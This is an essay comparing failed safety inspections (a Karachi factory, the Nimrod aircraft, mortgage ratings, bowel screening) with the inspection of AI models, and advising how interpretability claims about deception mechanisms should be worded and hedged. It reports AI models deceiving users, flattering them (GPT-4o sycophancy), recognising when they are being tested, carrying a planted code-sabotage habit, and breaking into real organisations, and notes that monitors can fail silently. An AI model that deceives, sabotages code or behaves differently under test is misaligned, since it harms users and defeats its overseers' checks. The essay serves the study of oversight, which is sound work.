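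The agencies estimated how many loans would default, largely from how loans had performed in the past. They had little data on the newer, riskier kinds of loan, or on how borrowers behaved when house prices stopped rising. This mattered because falling prices can cause many borrowers to default at once.

Suppose a slice loses money only if more than 20 of 100 loans default, and each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall across the country. Each loan has a 30% chance of defaulting if they fall and a 2.2% chance if they don't. The average chance of default is still about 5%, but the slice now has about a one-in-ten chance of losing money. Someone who checked only the average risk of each loan would see almost no difference between the two cases.

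Investors around the world relied on the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes foreign investors looking for an investment that was almost as safe as US government debt and paid slightly more, and finding it in triple-A mortgage securities.

Mortgage defaults began rising sharply in 2006. In July 2007, the rating agencies downgraded hundreds of securities based on risky mortgages within a few days. On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put on watch more than 8,000 mortgage securities and related investments, according to the Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A downgrade does not mean that a security failed to pay, but a triple-A rating should rarely need one.

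The agencies also had a reason not to look too closely, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The three largest agencies' combined annual revenue doubled to over $6 billion between 2002 and 2007, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The Senate report found that analysts at Moody's and Standard & Poor's knew mortgages were becoming riskier. A former Moody's manager later said he had not thought the ratings of repackaged mortgage securities were wrong, but that the company was devoting far too few resources to getting them right.

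Of the three disasters, this is the clearest example of false assurance leading people to take more risk. The Karachi factory and the Nimrod were operating before their inspections, but many investors would not have bought these securities without a high rating. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a federal office to oversee the agencies and required regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules, but issuers still usually pay for ratings.

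### An all-clear from bowel screening

For years, Britain's bowel cancer screening programmes asked people to send in stool samples, which laboratories tested for hidden blood. The test could miss a cancer that was not bleeding at the time, and it could not detect one that developed later. About nine in ten people screened for bowel cancer get a negative result, according to an abstract by Knudsen and colleagues in *The 11th Nordic Nutrition Conference NNC2016* (2016).

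One fear about negative results is that people will ignore symptoms. The other is that they will see less need for healthy habits, which *Understanding the potential and challenges of adenoma treatment as a prevention opportunity* calls the "health certificate" effect.

The evidence on how people respond to symptoms after a negative screening result comes mainly from interviews. *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* reports interviews with people who had received a negative result and then developed bowel cancer before their next test. They described the result as "an all clear" or said they had "passed". None had questioned it when the letter arrived, though some later recalled the written advice to watch for symptoms. Everyone interviewed had cancer, so the study cannot show how often a negative result makes people wait too long to seek help.

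Focus group participants in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result and potential impact* thought that a negative result might delay a visit to the doctor, but that they would still go if symptoms persisted. They more often expected such a delay in other people than in themselves. People may also act differently when they are ill than they expect to.

Randomised trials have tested how screening affects people's habits. In a Norwegian trial that Paula Berstad and colleagues reported in 2015, habits improved over 11 years in both groups, but slightly less among people invited for bowel screening. The researchers called any harmful effect modest. In a Dutch-Belgian trial of lung scans, fewer smokers in the screened group said two years later that they had quit, but the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers counted non-respondents as still smoking.

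These results only weakly support the fear that screening worsens people's habits. They also don't show that screening is a bad idea, because the benefit of finding cancers early could outweigh a small loss of good habits.

Some reassurance after a negative test is reasonable, but the result should not be used to dismiss a later symptom. As an invented example, suppose two in 1,000 people have bowel cancer and the test finds half of the cases. A negative result lowers a person's risk to about one in 1,000. If the person then develops a symptom that makes cancer 20 times as likely, the risk rises to about 2%, compared with about 4% if there had been no test. The person still has good reason to see a doctor.

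British programmes have since replaced the old test with one that is better at detecting blood. The new test misses fewer cancers, but people still need to know that it can miss some.

### Comparing the inspections

| | Karachi factory | Nimrod | Mortgage ratings | Bowel screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid the inspector? | Companies seeking a certificate | The Ministry of Defence, which operated the aircraft | Banks selling the securities | The public health service |
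| Were the limits written down? | Unclear, because the audit report is not public | Partly, but alongside false claims | Partly, but a triple-A grade did not show them | Yes |
| Did they reach the decision-maker? | No sign that they reached buyers | No | Often not | Yes, but only some patients noticed |
| Were failures reported back? | No sign that Shaikh's findings reached RINA | Leaks were known but not used | Yes, but mostly after the sales | Yes, through cancers found between tests |
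| Could anyone refuse approval? | Yes, RINA | Yes, the ministry's team and QinetiQ | Yes, but banks could go to another agency | No approval needed, and patients could still see a doctor |

The inspector's pay, an obvious explanation for the failures, explains the Nimrod case poorly. The ministry was paying for advice about its own aircraft and had good reason to want it accurate, but its team and its adviser both approved the work without properly reading it.

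Written warnings about the limits of an inspection did not help much either, because someone still had to read them and act on them. The Nimrod reports showed that many hazards were still open, and the screening materials included advice to watch for symptoms. In the Nimrod case, two organisations had the job of acting on the warnings and the power to refuse approval, but neither refused.

Bowel screening did best on most of the five points and appears to have done the least harm through false assurance. Its better design may not be the reason, because a delayed diagnosis usually harms one person, while an inaccurate rating can mislead thousands of investors.

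### Which lessons apply to AI?

AI developers usually pay for the inspection of their own models and earn money by releasing them. They are like banks that pay for ratings, except that the inspectors are on their own staff. Haddon-Cave wanted independent regulation, but he also wanted the people who operated and maintained aircraft to help write the risk cases, because outside consultants often knew too little about the aircraft. His reasoning suggests that the researchers who know how a company trained its model should still help inspect it, and that outsiders with enough access should check their work. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies could provide this check, but only if the evaluators examine the evidence more carefully than QinetiQ did.

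Anthropic compares well with the organizations involved in the three disasters at writing down limits. Its system cards and risk reports describe many weaknesses in its methods. It is less certain that the people who need to know about these weaknesses learn of them, since the company's public announcements have left out important ones. The executives who approve a release can read the full evidence, but outsiders can't tell how much of it those executives read.

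People who judge risk do sometimes take failures into account, as when Anthropic raised its risk rating in September 2026. This is better than the Nimrod team's neglect of fuel leaks, but Anthropic made the change only after models had broken into real organisations. A hidden fault that had not yet caused an incident would give no such warning.

A company's leaders can refuse to release a model, but the Nimrod case suggests that this power is not enough when everyone expects approval. Relying on a good record carries a similar danger. Anthropic gave considerable weight to experience with earlier models in its case for Claude Mythos Preview. That experience is relevant evidence, but it covers far less time than the Nimrod's 30 years, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked.

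AI researchers have one great advantage over the inspectors in these cases. They can examine the same model thousands of times, change its internals and run it again. A factory auditor who suspects that managers unlocked the doors for a visit can't make them forget that the auditor is coming. Anthropic attempted something similar with Mythos Preview by suppressing the model's apparent awareness of being tested.

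Researchers can also plant a fault in a test model and see whether their methods find it. Testing the Nimrod's safety case this way, by making the aircraft leak fuel in flight, would have endangered its crew. When Anthropic's audit missed a planted habit of inserting flaws into code, the company learned of a weakness in the audit without anyone being hurt.

Every copy of a model starts with the same weights, so a finding about one copy applies to the others in the same conditions. Aircraft, by contrast, age differently, and parts of the insulation on the Nimrod's hot-air pipes had deteriorated or were missing. But identical copies also share any fault the researchers miss, much as thousands of mortgages shared the risk of falling house prices. A company may also give a copy new tools or instructions after the inspection, and people may then use it in ways nobody examined, as crews did with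 the Nimrod's hot-air pipe.

Repeating an inspection helps less when every attempt misses the same things. Suppose a method misses half of all deceptive mechanisms. Five attempts together would miss only about 3% if the misses were independent, but they would still miss half if the method always missed the same kinds of mechanism. A sparse autoencoder with no feature for a mechanism could miss it in every transcript, so researchers would need a different method to find it.

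## How should an interpretability claim be worded?

An interpretability claim should state what the researchers examined, which tool they used, how often that tool finds what they were looking for when it is there, and what they still don't know. Researchers have proposed rules for wording claims, each of which prevents a particular mistake. Some require only a few extra words, but others require new experiments.

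### What should a claim report?

Barez and colleagues want every result to be reported with its coverage and the limits of the tools behind it, so that nobody mistakes a partial search for a full one. Coverage depends on how it is defined, so a percentage alone is not enough. One of their measures is the share of prompts on which disabling the identified components changes the model's performance by at least some amount, τ. Suppose disabling a circuit lowers the model's confidence in its usual answer by at least ten points on 60 of 100 prompts, and by at least one point on 95. Researchers could report coverage of either 60% or 95%, so they should also report τ, and preferably choose it in advance.

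A claim should also be worded so that evidence could refute it. In *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, and asked researchers to turn their intuitions into testable hypotheses. "This feature represents deception" is hard to refute, because its defenders can explain away any counterexample. It is much easier to test the claim that the feature will be active in at least 90% of new transcripts in which the model lies and in at most 1% of honest ones.

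Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions. They suggest several ways to test a hypothesis, including replacing the part of the model it describes with a version built by hand. Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2020, when they replaced the parts of an image model that they thought detected curves with simple parts they had designed themselves. If the replacement doesn't work, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

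Comparisons with simple baselines stop a method from getting credit for something an easier one does equally well. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a method with random directions, single neurons and ordinary probes, and comparing the effect of disabling a circuit with that of disabling the same number of random components. Sharkey and colleagues add that the tasks should be realistic and not chosen to suit the method. They don't require interpretability methods to always outperform the alternatives, since one that performs about as well may have other advantages. The wording of a claim should still make clear which method did better.

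Running the same analysis on a network with random weights helps expose false positives. When Méloux and colleagues turned this comparison into a statistical test for probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects were much smaller. They consider passing it "a very low bar". For a more demanding test, researchers can convert a simple program into a network's weights, then check whether their method recovers the program. This shows both what the method misses and what it wrongly reports.

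Researchers should also report how they chose their examples. Barez and colleagues criticise existing work for often presenting carefully selected cases and leaving out the failures. Anthropic's technical account of its 2025 circuit research avoided this by stating that the published examples were successes and estimating how often the method worked.

Giving a margin of error is harder for an explanation than for a percentage. Méloux and colleagues point out that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. When that happens, the uncertainty is large even if every measurement is precise. Repeating the analysis with different random starting points or reworded prompts is a partial check. If a feature appears in only two of five runs, a claim about it should include that count.

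Independent review matters because companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the result, as Sharkey and colleagues warn. Barez and colleagues cite a proposal by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform where researchers could track and audit claims across papers.

Finally, Barez and colleagues advise developers to combine internal evidence with behavioural tests, adversarial tests and, where possible, formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property), rather than treat it as sufficient. One reason is that interpretability tools can fail silently. If a feature stops tracking deception when users write in a new slang, a monitor based on it produces no error message, and its output looks the same as it would if there were no deception.

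Following all these rules would take a lot of work. Barez and colleagues admit that a full evaluation by their own standards could require too many resources for large studies, and that some of the thresholds lack a theoretical basis. An early research note can reasonably meet a lower standard than a claim that supports a release.

### Rewording "no deception circuit exists"

Barez and colleagues would replace "no deception circuit exists" with "no deception circuit was found within nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores". Nodes are a model's components, edges are the connections between them, and an attribution score estimates how much each one contributes to the behaviour under study. With the new wording, researchers report what they found and where they looked, rather than making a claim about the whole model.

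The top 10% by score may not be the most dangerous 10%. If two routes can each produce a deceptive answer, disabling either one may change little, so both could get low scores. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger could also score near zero if none of the prompts contains the trigger. The reader therefore needs to know which prompts the researchers used and whether their method finds such mechanisms when they exist.

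A fuller version, with invented figures, might read:

> We looked for a mechanism that makes Model X deceive users and found none. We traced circuits on 2,000 prompts that contained an incentive to mislead, using a replacement model that imperfectly imitates Model X, and examined the nodes and edges with attribution scores in the top 10%. The same procedure found 12 of the 20 mechanisms we planted in test models (60%, 95% interval 39–78%) and produced no false positives on 20 harmless models. It could miss mechanisms that are in lower-scoring nodes and edges, that our prompts do not trigger, or that the replacement model does not copy.

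The detection rate is the most useful addition. Because the planted cases tested the whole procedure, the 60% already accounts for mechanisms outside the top 10%. If someone thought before the search that the chance of a deceptive mechanism was 10%, finding nothing should lower it to about 4%. Given the uncertainty in the detection rate, the figure could be from 2% to 6%, or higher still if natural mechanisms are harder to find than planted ones.

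A company's public post has to be shorter, but it can keep the most important limit:

> **Partial search finds no deception mechanism in Model X**
>
> We searched part of Model X for a mechanism that makes it deceive users and did not find one. The same search missed 8 of the 20 mechanisms we planted in test models, so Model X could still contain a deception mechanism. We based our decision to release it mainly on other tests, which the system card describes.

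The last sentence should be included only if it is true. "Missed 8 of 20" is no longer than "our tools are imperfect", and it shows how imperfect they are.

A regulator needs more detail, in a form that makes omissions easy to spot:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Finding | The search found no mechanism for deceiving users in Model X, version 3 |
| Parts examined | Nodes and edges with top-10% attribution scores |
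| Prompts | 2,000 in English, all written to give the model a reason to mislead |
| Tool | A replacement model that imitates Model X imperfectly |
| Performance on known cases | Found 12 of 20 planted mechanisms (95% interval 39–78%); no false alarms on 20 harmless models |
| Not covered | Lower-scoring parts, other languages, tasks spread over several sessions, untested triggers, and anything the replacement model does not copy |
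| Changes since the search | Two weeks of further training |
| Outside check | An independent team repeated the search on 200 of the prompts |
| Role in the release decision | Supporting evidence only; behavioural tests carried most of the weight |

The row on later changes could matter most in this case, because the model has changed somewhat since the search. Precise wording can also reveal that a result is too weak to use. If the researchers had searched only the replacement model, they would have to say so, and Barez and colleagues consider such a finding far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical.

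### How do proponents hedge in practice?

Neel Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. In his May 2025 essay, he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide such safeguards for AI far more intelligent than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He thought people had correctly noticed that a deceptive model could fake its answers, but had overlooked equally serious problems with reading its internals.

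Sceptics' headlines can also claim more than their evidence supports. The title of Nanda's essay says flatly that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, so someone who saw only the title would miss his qualifications. He described his reasons as his own view, said he was not that confident in them, and declined to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. He also changed the essay's framing after realising that he had been arguing against a stronger claim than Amodei had made. He still wanted interpretability among a range of imperfect safeguards, because it might catch some things that other methods miss.

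Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had published its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders two months earlier. Publishing such results is a kind of hedge, because a field that reports only its successes looks more reliable than it is.

Negative results need careful wording as well. In one of DeepMind's tests, researchers trained classifiers on a small number of SAE features and checked how well they worked on unfamiliar kinds of text. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that this did not really measure whether SAEs had found a model's concepts. He thought that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten an ordinary probe. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so losing to a simpler method still counted against SAEs. He added that several failed applications and known flaws had also changed his mind, and that it was awkward to convey this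 overall judgement alongside the research. The evidence clearly supports the claim that SAEs did worse than probes on this task, but more evidence would be needed to claim that SAEs don't find a model's real concepts.

In December 2025, the team announced a broader turn to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would give less priority to fully reverse-engineering models, work on specific safety problems and measure progress on test tasks. Barez and colleagues describe this approach as favouring methods that allow immediate intervention without fully understanding the model. The approach also makes claims easier to word. "This probe caught 80 of 100 harmful requests, and a text filter caught 70" leaves less room for exaggeration than "we understand how the model recognises harm". A reader could still wrongly assume that the probe would do as well on other kinds of request.

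Companies' technical papers often describe the limits of their tools in useful detail. Specialists reading the research paper on Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, could learn that the lens is most informative about 38–92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Barez and colleagues report. The words it produces are noisy before that range and mostly reflect the model's upcoming output after it.

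Detection rates are harder to find. Anthropic was candid about the weaknesses of the methods it used to study test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview but gave no error rates for them, so a regulator could not tell how much weight to give a reassuring result.

### Should researchers write defensively?

Casper blamed researchers' sweeping statements for some public misconceptions, and a commenter on his post suggested that researchers write in a way that guards against deliberate misuse. Sharkey and colleagues cite the a16z claim and similarly urge the field to communicate cautiously so that its results are harder to abuse. They also warn that selective transparency can actively mislead.

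Opponents of defensive wording say that papers already state their limits, that writing defensively takes effort, and that a young field needs enthusiasm to attract talented people. Defensive wording would probably not have stopped a16z, but it could prevent honest misreading by a journalist on a deadline or an executive who reads only the summary.

Christopher Potts, a linguist who wants to recruit more of his "smartest colleagues" to interpretability, defends the field against sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a discussion document for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He is reluctant to dismiss whole areas of research because he remembers when people mocked neural networks as a dead end. Some sceptics think large models are too complex to explain, and he replies that they should be easier to understand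 than living things because people built them. That is a reason to keep trying, but it is not evidence that current methods work, and people did not design the mechanisms that a model learns in training.

Potts gives examples to rebut the claim that interpretability has not improved AI. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus built a better image classifier by using a method for explaining an existing one. Later, researchers found induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has already seen, and this discovery led to improvements in another type of model.

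Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had "not really come close" to making AI safer. His example was the extreme sycophancy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that flattered its users. As far as the public knew, people noticed the sycophancy from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

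His definition of interpretability seems to shift. When he argues that interpretability has improved AI, he includes informal analysis based on intuition and trial and error. Informal analysis also found the causes in the GPT-4o case, but he does not count that as a success for interpretability. Including informal analysis gives the field at least one safety success, and excluding it removes some of the field's contributions to better models. Anyone making a claim about what interpretability has achieved should therefore say which methods they include.

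Potts calls interpretability one of his "very favorite research areas of all time" in the same document where he admits it lacks a safety success story, so researchers can be both candid and enthusiastic. The objection about resources is stronger, but mainly against experiments. Writing "some features" instead of "features" takes almost no effort, whereas planting 20 mechanisms in test models would take considerable time and computing power.

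### Do hedges work?

Much of the best evidence comes from health news, where researchers have compared press releases with the stories that followed. Sumner and colleagues examined 462 press releases from 20 British universities for *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014). When a release claimed causation from a study that showed only correlation, 81% of the news stories exaggerated in the same way, compared with 18% when the release made no such claim. Some of that gap may exist because certain topics tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently.

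In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues ran a randomised trial with nine press offices and 312 press releases, asking for headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, explicit warnings about cause and effect, or both. Press offices did not always use the wording they were assigned, and the differences between the assigned groups were small. When a published release had a headline that matched the evidence, the news headline did too 60% of the time, compared with 32% for other releases. Only about 20% of news stories repeated an explicit warning when the release included one. More cautious releases did not get noticeably less coverage.

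This suggests putting the limits of an interpretability result in the announcement's headline or main claim, because journalists are likely to drop a separate caveat. If the headline is "Partial search finds no deception mechanism", news reports may keep the word "partial". They are less likely to mention a paragraph near the end about the number of features still to find, although Axios did keep that caveat in 2024.

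Stating uncertainty seems to reduce trust in a speaker only a little. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They gave some participants a figure alone, such as the unemployment rate, and others the figure with its uncertainty. A numerical range caused little or no loss of trust in the figure or its source, while vague verbal warnings reduced trust slightly more. This favours wording an interpretability claim with a count such as "12 of 20" rather than a warning such as "may not be fully reliable".

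Hedging a claim can make researchers more credible. In a 2008 experiment on news about cancer research, Jensen found that readers trusted both the scientists and the journalists more when a story included the study's limitations, particularly when the scientists had pointed them out.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain et al., 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this conflict of interest, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A company that has listed a result's limitations in a long appendix might similarly feel freer to make a bolder claim in the headline.

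None of these experiments tested claims about AI models, and trusting a news story is different from approving a model's release. A regulator who reads that a search missed 8 of 20 planted mechanisms knows enough to discount the result, but someone still has to ask for that number and use it.
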